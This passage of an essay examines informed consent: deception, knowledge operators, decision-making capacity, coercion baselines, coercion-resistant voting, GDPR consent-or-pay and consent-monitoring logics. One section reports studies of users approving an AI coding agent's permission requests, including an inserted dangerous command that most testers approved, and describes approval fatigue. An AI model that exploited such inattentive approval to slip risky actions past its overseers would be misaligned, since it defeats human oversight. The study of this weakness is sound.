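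*Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that people think a lie rules out consent when it concerns the essence of the act, but not when it concerns a side issue. Testing this requires a measure of "essence" that doesn't rely on judgments about consent. It isn't clear how the hypothesis applies to Ana's case, because who owns the research company could be part of the essence of sharing a record or only a side issue.

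These findings affect how deceived consent could be detected, though they don't show that it is valid. If the clinic paid members of the public to label its past cases, many might mark the misled Ana as having consented. Even people who discover a deception may not complain. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which consumers who had neglected to read the fine print were demoralized by it once they discovered the deception, and declined to seek redress. A truthful line on Ana's form could have the same effect on her, even though the receptionist contradicted it.

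### What it takes for Ana to know

Logicians write the usual definition of knowledge with an operator, K, which here means "Ana knows that". K p is true at a step of a history if p is true at that step in every history that has looked the same to Ana up to then, because she can't rule those histories out.

This model has four histories. In each, Ana signs on Monday and the agent sends her record on Wednesday, so the clinic's trace is the same in all four. *Private* means that the company is privately owned, and *hospital* means that the company belongs to the university hospital.

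| History | Actual owner | What Ana learns before signing | Histories she can't rule out | Knows the owner? | Right about the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | private | The receptionist says "private" | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | private | The receptionist says "hospital" | 2 and 3 | No | No |
| 3 | hospital | The receptionist says "hospital" | 2 and 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | private | The receptionist says "hospital", but Ana has read the truth in the newspaper | 4 | Yes | Yes |

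Ana is misled in history 2. *Private* is true there but false in history 3, which looks the same to her, so K *private* is false. She is confident that the hospital owns the company, but she doesn't know it. K *hospital* is false because *hospital* is false in history 2, and nobody can rule out the history they are actually in.

In history 3, the receptionist tells Ana the truth and she believes it, but she still doesn't know who owns the company, because a lie would have sounded the same. A rule that lets the agent share only when Ana knows the owner would therefore block a transfer that nobody has reason to object to. Removing history 2 from the model would solve this, but it would also remove the deception that the rule is meant to catch.

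A weaker condition, that Ana's belief is true, gives the right answer in all four rows. Bioethicists have made similar choices. According to Dougherty, Beauchamp requires true belief about the act, whereas he and Faden required only justified belief in their earlier book. Justified belief is not enough here, because Ana has good reason to trust the receptionist even in the case where she is misled.

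The operator also overstates what people know. Suppose that p implies q in every history of the model. If Ana knows p, then p is true in every history she can't rule out, so q is too, and she knows q. In the model, she therefore knows every consequence of what she knows. For example, if she knows from the form that the company will receive her postcode and date of birth, and those are enough to identify her, then in the model she knows that the company can identify her, even if she has never made the connection.

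The result depends mostly on what "looks the same to Ana" means. Suppose the engineers decide that two histories look different to her whenever the forms in front of her have different words. Then she counts as knowing what any accurate form says, even one she signed without reading, so the definition removes the disputed distinction between disclosure and understanding. To represent understanding, the engineers have to specify what she took in, which is the fact they were missing in the first place.

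Even a perfect knowledge operator wouldn't quite match validity. In another of Dougherty's cases, a nurse correctly tells a patient that a doctor will pass a tube down his throat to take a tissue sample. The patient insists that the tube is for a camera, but adds that he is happy with either procedure. His consent to the tissue sample is valid despite his mistake. Likewise, if Ana had said that she didn't care who owned the company, the receptionist's mistake wouldn't affect the validity of her consent.

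### How much people understand

The largest body of evidence comes from clinical trials. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. About 76 percent understood that they were free to withdraw at any time, and 67 percent understood the risks and side effects. Only 55 percent could name at least one risk, and 52 percent understood randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

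Each of these percentages concerns one item, so fewer people will have understood everything. If the figures for withdrawal and randomization described the same group, as few as 28 percent might have understood both (76 + 52 − 100). Understanding had not improved over 30 years. People did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words, and Tam and colleagues suspect that questions with fixed answer choices exaggerate understanding.

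Better forms improve understanding somewhat. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients considering a stroke-prevention study. Each person read one of three forms and answered 14 questions without looking back at it. Readers got 65.7 percent right with the original 21-page form, 79.3 percent with a 14-page version in much simpler language, but only 69.3 percent with a three-page version.

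Despite these differences, 95.2 percent of participants felt well or very well informed, with little variation between the forms. They were not deciding about their own treatment, so real patients might read more carefully. But *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022) reports a similar gap among patients at a cancer centre. Most rated their comprehension as high, yet 20 percent could not correctly name their own diagnosis.

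This gap weakens one defence of poorly informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* describes a proposal by Keren and Lev that consent can remain valid if patients know that their comprehension is poor and withhold judgment accordingly. That may cover a patient who says, "I can't follow this, but I want to go ahead," but not people who misunderstand and feel well informed. They will also tick a box that reads "I have understood the above."

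Some recent studies found much better comprehension. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), 86.4 percent of 884 participants scored at least five out of seven on a comprehension test, and adding a video made no difference. Participants in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), averaged 6.81 out of 8, though that test had no validated pass mark. Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and a total score doesn't show which questions people got wrong. Someone who scores five out of seven might have missed either two minor details or both the main risk and the alternatives.

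People read little of what they agree to when they sign up for something online. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people join a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would take at least 15 minutes to read, and 98 percent missed clauses that let the company share their data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

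### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

AI agents now ask for permission many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. The user is then the consent-giver, the agent the consent-receiver and the click the consent token. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan, users refuse 39 percent of the time, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

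In a more direct test by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

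These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of commands are dangerous, that users approve 97 percent of the safe ones, and that they approve 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. The share of dangerous commands among those approved is then

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089,

or 0.89 percent. After 50 requests, when users approve about 95 percent of dangerous commands, the share is 0.98 percent. The click has hardly changed the odds.

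These results call for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and because Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, ordinary users also seem keen to avoid the questions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have at some point turned off the questions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

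### Four abilities

The testers who approved a dangerous command were presumably able to recognise it, but didn't. Ana, by contrast, is sedated and can't follow the form however hard she tries, so she is incompetent to decide as well as uninformed.

O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, defines decision-making capacity as the ability to make the decision that best reflects one's values. It requires the cognitive ability to judge what to do in light of the facts, and the strength of will to form an intention and stick to it. Advanced dementia can destroy this cognitive ability, and severe depression or addiction can impair strength of will.

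Clinicians usually work with a list of four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988:

- Understanding: Ana can grasp the relevant information, such as the fact that a company will receive her record.
- Appreciation: she can see that this applies to her own situation. A patient who accurately explains the risks of an untreated infection but denies having one lacks appreciation.
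- Reasoning: she can compare the options and their consequences in light of what she cares about.
- Expressing a choice: she can communicate a decision and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

A consent token is evidence mainly of the fourth, and weak evidence even of that, because a single signature doesn't show whether Ana would give the same answer ten minutes later.

Competence varies with the decision. O'Neil notes that someone able to decide about treatment may be unable to make a similarly complex decision about joining a study, if they can't appreciate how research differs from ordinary care. In Dougherty's example, someone needs a different degree of sobriety to get a tattoo than to ride a roller coaster. Competence also varies over time. Ana might have been able to decide about her record on the morning of her procedure, and will be able to again by the evening.

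### Assessing competence

Grisso and Appelbaum later developed a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which takes about 20 minutes. The clinician describes the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, then asks the patient to explain them back. The clinician also asks whether the patient thinks the information applies to them, how the options compare, and which one they want. The interview gives a score for each ability but has no overall pass mark, so the clinician still has to decide whether the patient is competent.

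Clinicians don't always agree on who is competent to consent. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors watched videotaped interviews and judged whether each person could consent to treatment. They agreed on 98 percent of judgments about healthy older people but on only 56 percent of those about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Agreement was higher in a later study in which doctors first applied specific legal standards. In unclear cases, where the clinic most needs an atom such as *competent*, its value would depend heavily on who did the assessment.

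A clinician can also fail to notice that a patient is unable to decide. Millum and Bromwich imagine a sociable, middle-aged patient with undetected early-onset Alzheimer's disease who can't remember the relevant facts long enough to weigh them. He says yes, and his doctor has no reason to doubt him. She may be justified in going ahead, but his consent is invalid, and this can matter later if the effects are reversible. If the clinic finds out on Thursday that Ana was too drowsy to decide, it has reason to ask the research company to delete her record, even if nobody was to blame for sending it.

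### Should riskier decisions require more ability?

Many clinicians examine a patient's competence more closely when a bad choice would be dangerous. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this practice in 1989 by arguing that the threshold for competence itself should rise with the risk. With any threshold, clinicians will override some people who could have decided for themselves and leave others to harm themselves through choices they weren't competent to make. The second mistake becomes more serious as the risk rises, so it makes sense to require a higher level of competence for riskier choices.

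Critics object that the sliding threshold confuses danger with difficulty, since a risky decision can be simple and a safe one complicated. It also means that a patient with appendicitis might be competent to accept surgery but not to refuse it, because refusing is much riskier, even though both decisions answer the same question using the same facts. A doctor could then use the test to question the competence of only those patients who disagree with her.

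It may be better to keep the threshold for competence fixed and ask for stronger evidence that the person meets it when the risk is higher. A brief check is enough before a blood test, but an irreversible operation justifies a proper interview. This explains why clinicians take more care when more is at stake, without implying that a person becomes less able as the risk rises. Software could likewise pass high-stakes requests to a human assessor, though someone would have to decide which requests those are.

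The case for treating "yes" and "no" differently is stronger when the default is to leave someone alone. O'Neil says that people who are not competent to join a study can still have the power to veto it, which requires less competence. Dougherty makes a similar point about someone too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medication. Medical staff might be allowed to provide it on request, for the patient's own good, but that doesn't entitle them to force it on a patient who refuses. The clinic should therefore disregard the signature Ana gave while sedated, but respect her refusal if she mumbles that she doesn't want to share anything.

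### One "yes" and a date of birth

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) found in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* that laypeople's judgments about valid consent depended consistently on whether the person had the capacities needed for an autonomous decision, but not on whether the person used them. On that view, a capable adult who agrees on a whim has still given valid consent.

A signature may not show whether a patient was alert or drowsy, and more signatures wouldn't necessarily help. Someone who approves a hundred sensible requests may have judged each one or may approve everything. Anthropic's study distinguished these cases by swapping in commands that a careful person should refuse. A clinic could in principle do the same with a decoy consent form, but the result would apply only to that decision at that moment, and a patient who signed it might be inattentive rather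 than incompetent.

Software can easily check age, but at best an age check shows that the person who completed it was over a certain age. It doesn't show that the same person then clicked "agree", which is uncertain on a shared family computer, and it doesn't measure any of the four abilities. Young children are unable to make many decisions, but an age limit also excludes some competent teenagers.

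O'Neil explains that when a patient is too young to consent, researchers usually need permission from a parent or other surrogate, as well as the child's own assent if the child can give or refuse it. A system that records only the parent's click would not capture a child's refusal. The check is even less informative for adults. Ana passes it an hour after her procedure, just as she would have that morning.

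## Uncoerced: threats, pressure and the cost of refusing

The Ana whose manager threatens to dismiss her would pass any test of competence. She has read the form, knows who owns the company, and has correctly concluded that signing is her best option. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, observes that victims of coercion do what they most want to do in the circumstances. A robber's victim would rather hand over the money than die, but would much rather not have to choose. Ana's reasoning is sound too, and the problem is the options her manager has left her.

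### Threats, offers and baselines

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a baseline in 1969. In *Coercion*, Kiener explains that Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires. The manager's proposal is a threat on both baselines, because whatever Ana does with her medical record, she would normally keep her job and has a right to keep it.

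The baselines give different answers in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

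The same test selects the other baseline in another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman discusses. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict perform an unpleasant task. Even if morality requires the supplier to sell nothing, the addict prefers the usual sale, so the statistical baseline applies and the demand is a threat. Critics object that a person's preferences shouldn't determine which baseline is right.

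The size of the penalty may matter as well. Zimmerman holds that a proposal coerces someone only if

u(comply and avoid the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ n,

where u measures how good an outcome is for that person and n is a positive threshold. "Your money or your life" easily passes. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" fails, because losing the money is worse than having tied shoelaces. Zimmerman is unsure about someone who demands $199 by threatening to ruin a $200 blazer.

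Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, sees no need to set a minimum severity for threats that undermine consent. We expect people to withstand some pressure before they harm others, so a weak threat is a poor excuse for wrongdoing. But if Ana signs only because of a minor threat from her manager, it is hard to see why her weakness should give the clinic a right to her record.

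### Does coercion require a wrong?

Dougherty describes a customer who wants to enter a nightclub's VIP area. In one version, the customer threatens to stop coming. In the other, the customer threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, and the club is short of money, so the owner agrees in both versions.

A non-moralized account defines coercion without mentioning right and wrong. Zimmerman's compares the threatened outcome with a morally neutral baseline, usually the normal course of events. Joel Feinberg's is based on how harmful the person considers the alternatives and how much pressure they feel. In both nightclub cases, the owner stands to lose the same $1,000 and feels the same pressure, so these accounts imply that the customer coerces the owner either in both cases or in neither.

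On a moralized account of coercion, a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate. Customers are entitled to take their business elsewhere, so threatening to do so isn't coercive, but threatening to spread lies is. Alan Wertheimer's version adds that the victim must be entitled to give in. Threatening to trample your flowers unless you commit murder therefore isn't coercive, because you aren't entitled to commit murder to save them.

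Dougherty judges the owner's consent valid in the boycott case and invalid in the rumour case. Most people would surely agree, which is a strong argument for a moralized account of valid consent. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moralized accounts often admit they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent.

Zimmerman has a different reason for leaving morality out of the definition of coercion. People argue about whether low-paid work under capitalism is coercive because they think coercion would count against capitalism. Zimmerman points out that if coercion already presupposes a wrong, we must first decide whether capitalism is unjust, and then we no longer need to know whether the work is coercive. On Zimmerman's view, coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and a definition should make that connection clear.

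Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, argues that each side describes something real. One concept of coercion helps us decide who has acted wrongly and which agreements bind, and it needs a moral baseline. The other concept is of something bad in a person's life, being subject to someone else's will. A woman who leaves her religious community because her partner would otherwise end the relationship may be coerced in this second sense, even though the partner is entitled to end it.

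The moral baseline therefore matters most for the validity of Ana's consent, but it is harder to get from data than the statistical baseline. Personnel records might show what normally happens to clinic employees, but they can't establish what the clinic owes them. A wrongful demand can also become normal. Garnett describes a publicly funded pharmacist who should dispense medicine for free but demands a $50 kickback. If he had demanded it from everyone for years, paying would be what normally happens, and the demand would no longer count as a threat under the statistical baseline.

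### Threats from a third party

Suppose Ana's brother makes the threat instead of her manager. He says he will throw her out of their flat unless she signs, and nobody at the clinic knows.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer think such consent can be valid, because the person receiving it has not coerced anyone. O'Neil applies this approach to an outside researcher who recruits prisoners and does not know that prison staff are threatening to make life worse for anyone who refuses. On this view, the prisoners' consent is involuntary only if the researcher wrongs them, for instance by neglecting a duty to relieve the pressure.

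Millum (2013) disagrees in *Consent Under Pressure*. In his example, a coercer tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she gives someone else $500. She pays, escapes him and asks the recipient for the money back. Millum thinks the recipient ought to return it, because the decision to pay was never really hers. He is less sure what should happen if the recipient took the money innocently and has already spent it. On this view, the research company should delete Ana's record once it learns about her brother, but it is less clear what the company owes her if it has already used the data.

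A rule this strict could invalidate much ordinary consent. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) imagines a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened him. The man pays only because of the threat, yet the bodyguard is clearly entitled to the fee. Enoch also considers a bystander who knows nothing of the threat and whom the victim pays on the coercer's orders. He thinks the bystander is closer to the bodyguard than to the coercer, though he finds this case less clear. He proposes that people consent to one thing *rather than another*, so whether their consent is valid can depend on the alternative.

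Philosophers also disagree about consent-receivers who know about the coercion. In another of Millum's cases, a coercer will beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop him, and she asks the tattooist to go ahead. Millum holds that her consent is invalid but that the tattooist may proceed, because this is a reasonable joint decision. Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the consent must be valid, because she has no grounds to resent the tattooist or demand an apology. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that validity depends on whether the consent-receiver gives the victim every option he has a duty to offer, and none that he has a duty not to offer. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, think that consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid. Such consent weakens the receiver's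 duty without removing it, so an act can be permissible on balance and still wrong the victim.

Exactly what the coercer demands also matters. Dougherty describes a bully who will smash a victim's glasses unless the victim *asks* a stranger for a pinch. The request alone saves the glasses, so a stranger who knows this has no permission to pinch. Likewise, Ana signs the same form whether her brother only wants to see her signature or insists that the company receive the record. In the first case, sending the record does nothing for her, while in the second she may sincerely want the clinic to send it.

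### Desperation and large payments

Zimmerman compares two cases. In the first, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there. The man will starve if he refuses. In the second, a rival factory owner who had nothing to do with the kidnapping finds him first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevented him from being somewhere better.

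According to Feinberg, an offer can be coercive even if the person making it didn't cause the other person's desperation. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. Feinberg calls this offer coercive because it leaves her no choice except an unacceptable one.

But a lack of acceptable alternatives can't be enough to invalidate consent. O'Neil points out that a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy only because the alternative is death, and nobody thinks this makes the consent involuntary. Still, not every bargain with a desperate person is binding. If a passer-by agrees to rescue a drowning man only in return for his life savings, Zimmerman thinks the man's promise to pay is probably void because the terms are so exploitative, even though the passer-by didn't push him in.

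Large payments raise a similar problem. Many members of medical research review boards think a payment puts excessive pressure on people whenever it induces them to take part. O'Neil finds this puzzling, since we don't say the same about pay for other risky jobs. Another view is that a payment is excessive if it leaves no *reasonable* alternative, but then a generous enough offer could make a comfortably off person unable to consent. A narrower version applies only to people whose alternatives are unacceptable, which brings back the problem of the cancer patient.

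On the moralized view, an offer of money never makes consent involuntary by itself, but a broken promise about money can. Suppose a researcher promises $100 for each of four stages. After two stages, a participant wants to leave with the $200 she has earned, but the researcher now says she will get $400 if she finishes and nothing if she leaves. If she stays only for that reason, her consent to the last two stages is involuntary. Money might still cloud someone's judgment about a study's risks, though O'Neil cites evidence that higher payments make people more attentive to the risks.

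### Power without a threat

Dougherty imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that a man tends to smash the glasses of anyone who refuses to be pinched. She lets him pinch her to save her glasses. Her consent is invalid, even though he has said nothing and may intend nothing. According to Dougherty, consent under duress is normally invalid, even without an explicit threat, if the person gives it only because of a penalty for refusing and can legitimately complain about how that penalty changes their incentives.

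Scott Anderson argues in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) that philosophers since Nozick have concentrated too much on pressure and threats. On his alternative, as Kiener summarises it, someone coerces another person by using a significant difference in power to limit what that person can do. This explains why a request from a prison guard is different from the same request from a stranger, even when there is no penalty for refusing. But the guard still has to use the power, so inequality alone is not coercion on this account either.

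People can find it hard to refuse even a stranger with very little power over them. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Yale Law Journal, 2019). An experimenter asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over so the experimenter could search them in another room. A separate group only imagined the request. Most of that group thought a reasonable person would refuse, but 100 of the 103 people who faced the request complied. They also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others had imagined. In a second experiment, telling people they could refuse did not significantly reduce compliance.

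Sommers and Bohns followed this up in 2024 with other kinds of search and a different demographic sample, and again found that people underestimate compliance. The participants may have trusted a university researcher more than they would trust a police officer, and some may not have minded being searched, so high compliance doesn't show that the consent was invalid. But the results suggest that a reviewer who reads a log and thinks "she could just have said no" will tend to underestimate how hard it was to refuse.

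### What would have followed a refusal

Here are two versions of Ana's Monday, with the consequences of each choice. In both she signs, so the clinic records the same trace.

```
No threat
  Ana is handed the form
  ├── signs   → record sent, keeps job     (actual)
  └── refuses → nothing sent, keeps job

Threat
  Ana is handed the form
  ├── signs   → record sent, keeps job     (actual)
  └── refuses → nothing sent, loses job
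```

The trees differ only in the branch she doesn't take. A logic of branching time can describe that difference because it evaluates formulas on a tree instead of a single trace. In computation tree logic, the best-known example, A means "on every branch from here" and E means "on some branch from here". X means "at the next step". With *penalty* for a wrongful loss that somebody imposes on Ana for refusing, the condition at the moment of choice is:

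EX refuse ∧ AX(refuse → AG ¬penalty)

The formula means that Ana can refuse and that, if she does, no penalty ever follows. It is true in the first tree and false in the second. Replacing AG with EG would make it too weak. If the manager carries out only half of his threats, some branch after a refusal contains no dismissal, so Ana would count as free under the weaker formula.

The word "wrongful" in the definition of *penalty* brings in the moral baseline, so losing a customer's business would not count as a penalty but suffering false rumours would. The tree must also show the consequences as Ana sees them, because the manager's threat still works even if he is bluffing and would not dismiss her. The formula doesn't cover her motives. If she would happily have signed anyway, the threat didn't produce her consent and, on Dougherty's account, doesn't invalidate it.

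A logic of strategic ability makes a stronger demand. In alternating-time temporal logic, ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩ means that Ana has a strategy that works whatever everyone else does:

⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩ G(¬share ∧ ¬penalty)

This means that Ana can guarantee both that the agent never shares her record and that she never suffers a penalty. It closely matches Dougherty's point that duress takes away the option of refusing without suffering the penalty.

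The two formulas give different results for a manager who could dismiss Ana for refusing but never would. The first formula is true because no branch of the tree contains a dismissal. The second is false because Ana's safety depends on the manager's restraint. An engineer who chooses between them takes a position on whether unequal power undermines consent even when nobody uses it. The second formula may be too strict for most workplaces, where somebody nearly always has the power to punish a refusal.

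### Coercion resistance in voting

Cryptographers have precise definitions of protection against coercion for electronic elections. A secret ballot protects voters because a coercer can't punish disobedience he can't detect. Online voting makes voters harder to protect, since a coercer can demand a voter's password or watch her screen.

In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson define coercion resistance through a guessing game. A coercer demands a voter's secret credential, and she either hands over the real one or hands over a fake and secretly votes as she likes. The coercer sees everything the system makes public and guesses which she did. The system resists coercion if he does only negligibly better than he could from the election result alone. Their design accepts ballots with fake credentials and later discards them without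 revealing which they were.

Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt later gave a definition that measures how much protection remains. Roughly, the voter must have a way to achieve her own goal such that, for every test the coercer might use,

|P(test says "obeyed" if she obeys) − P(test says "obeyed" if she evades)| ≤ δ.

A smaller δ means better protection. It can't always be zero, because the result reveals some information about the votes. Suppose a coercer demands a "yes" from a voter who wants to vote "no", and two other people each vote "yes" with probability ½. The coercer's best test is whether the result shows at least two "yes" votes. She passes with probability ¾ if she obeys and ¼ if she doesn't, so δ is at least 0.5. With 100 other voters, this lower bound falls to about 0.08.

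These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The 2005 design assumes that the coercer can't interfere with registration, that the voter has a moment alone to vote over an anonymous channel, and that enough of the election authorities are honest. The coercer must also be uncertain about how other people will vote. A voter who doesn't trust the fake credential may obey the coercer anyway.

Consent is harder to protect this way. A vote total can hide how each person voted, but whether Ana's record reaches the company can reveal her answer, and the clinic needs to know what she really chose. She could sign in front of her brother and privately tell the clinic to ignore the form. That wouldn't help against her manager, who could look up her answer in the clinic's system.

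### When refusing costs money

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires consent to be "freely given", and its recitals explain that consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Many websites now test this rule with a "consent or pay" model, in which users either accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay a fee. Meta introduced it on Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023, initially charging €9.99 a month on the web.

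Whether the fee is a detriment or just a price depends on the baseline. If Meta owes nobody a free social network, free access in exchange for data looks like an offer. If users are entitled to refuse tracking without losing anything, the fee is a penalty for using that right.

In a July 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users must be free to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need without having to give up the service. The company should therefore offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court added that a company's market dominance doesn't by itself rule out valid consent but is an important factor.

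The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was stricter about large platforms. In April 2024 it said that in most cases they can't obtain valid consent if users can only choose between tracking and a fee, and that they should consider adding a free version without behavioural advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its consent-or-pay model under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires an equivalent service that uses less personal data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026.

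None of these decisions prohibits fees outright, so regulators still have to judge whether a particular fee is appropriate and whether the alternative is equivalent. They can't judge either from a log entry showing that a user clicked "accept" unless it also records what the other options offered and how much they cost.

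## Within scope and unrevoked: what consent monitors can check

Even if Ana understands the form, is able to decide and could refuse without penalty, her signature permits only certain acts. She might let the clinic send her blood results, but not her psychiatric notes, to one research company for a study of diabetes until the end of the year. The scope of her consent is this set of limits on who may do what, with which data, for which purpose and until when.

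Scope and revocation are the two conditions that we can settle with a good enough log. But someone has to work out the scope of a consent before a program can check whether an act falls within it.

### What fixes the scope

If you tell a friend that she can stay in your summer house while you are away, may she also bring her partner or her dog? Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* is about such questions, and Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out the three answers Dougherty compares.

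On the intention account, your consent covers the dog if you intend to release your friend from her duty not to bring it. Consent gives people control over what others may do, and choosing whether to consent is worth little if you can't also choose what you consent to. The successful communication account adds that your friend must correctly understand your intention, since an intention she doesn't know about can't guide what she does.

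Dougherty rejects both in favour of an evidential account. Your consent covers the dog if there is enough evidence that you meant to allow it. The evidence includes conventions about house guests, what you have said before, and whatever your friend would learn from the enquiries she ought to make, such as asking you. Evidence available to her counts even if she overlooks it. How strong the evidence has to be depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

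The main argument for this account is that consent matters because the recipient can use it to justify their behaviour to the person who gave it. Dougherty also objects that the other two accounts, which require you to intend what you permit, give the wrong answer when people make mistakes. Suppose you say "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but your friend has a Labrador. She may surely bring the Labrador, even if you privately meant to exclude Labradors.

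The accounts give the same answer for the case where Ana corrected her form, but different answers for two variations of it. The question in each row is whether her consent covers sending her full record.

| What happens | Intention | Successful communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana replaces "full record" with "blood results", and nobody reads the change | No | No | No, because the handwriting is there to read |
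| Ana leaves "full record" in place but thinks it means her blood results | No | No | Yes, unless the clinic should have noticed her mistake |
| Ana wants to send everything but ticks an ambiguous box marked "results", and the clinic guesses right | Yes | Yes | No, until the clinic has better evidence |

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects to results like the last one. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether the patient means to allow a biopsy. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that the patient did mean to allow it, we would naturally say that the doctor has discovered what the patient agreed to. But on Dougherty's account, the biopsy came within the scope of the consent only after the doctor investigated, although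 the patient did nothing in between.

The account also has the odd implication that a foreign-trained surgeon in a xenophobic area would commit physical assault by operating on a patient who doesn't mind, unless the surgeon has evidence that this patient accepts foreign-trained doctors. Ichikawa prefers to treat checking as a separate duty. A clinic that acts on an ambiguous tick without asking is careless with Ana's rights, but it doesn't violate them if she did want to send everything.

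That seems the better way to describe the case, because it distinguishes what Ana permitted from what the clinic had reason to believe. Woodard's more practical worry about the evidential account is that applying it requires people to weigh conventions, personal history, the stakes and the burden of asking, and they will often disagree about what was reasonable. A program that compares log entries does none of this weighing, so someone must first interpret Ana's form and enter the result.

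### Scope as a list of parameters

A monitor is a program that checks a trace against a rule and reports violations. An enforcer also blocks or changes events so that the trace satisfies the rule. Basin and colleagues built enforcers for data protection, and one of their rules is, in the notation used for the clinic:

G ∀u, d, p (Use(d, p) ∧ PersonalData(d, u) → (¬RevokeConsent(u, p) S GiveConsent(u, p)))

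Here u stands for a person, d for an item of data and p for a purpose, and ∀ means the rule applies to every person, item and purpose. Whenever a system uses an item of Ana's data for some purpose, she must have consented to that purpose at that step or earlier and not revoked her consent since.

In this rule, consent specifies a purpose but not an item of data. If Ana consents to research on her blood results only, the rule lets the clinic use everything it holds on her for research, because it has no field for that restriction. The consent event in *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, names a person and a class of data, such as addresses, but no purpose, so it could limit the clinic to blood results but not to research. *Enforcing the GDPR*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, includes the person, the purpose and the individual item, which would cover both limits.

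Recording a restriction doesn't guarantee that the system will apply it. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a system in which patients permit or deny a clinician access to a single record or to a whole episode of care. Before activating a new instruction, the system checks whether it contradicts an existing one for the same clinician and the same target. Suppose Ana permits a specialist to see everything from a hospital stay, then denies him access to one test result from it. The targets differ, so both instructions become active. When the specialist requests the result, the paper's evaluation formula requires only that some active permission cover it. The permission for the whole stay covers it, so under that formula her refusal has no effect.

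*Consent verification monitoring* describes organisations that add new types of data to existing classes or move old types under new ones. It requires that these changes never alter the scope of an earlier consent. If the clinic starts to file genetic sequences under "blood results", that doesn't mean Ana has agreed to share hers.

### Purpose

A system can usually identify the person, file, recipient and date involved in a transfer, but the purpose is harder to identify. When a clinic sends a patient's file to a company, the transfer looks the same whether the company studies diabetes or sells lists of diabetics to insurers.

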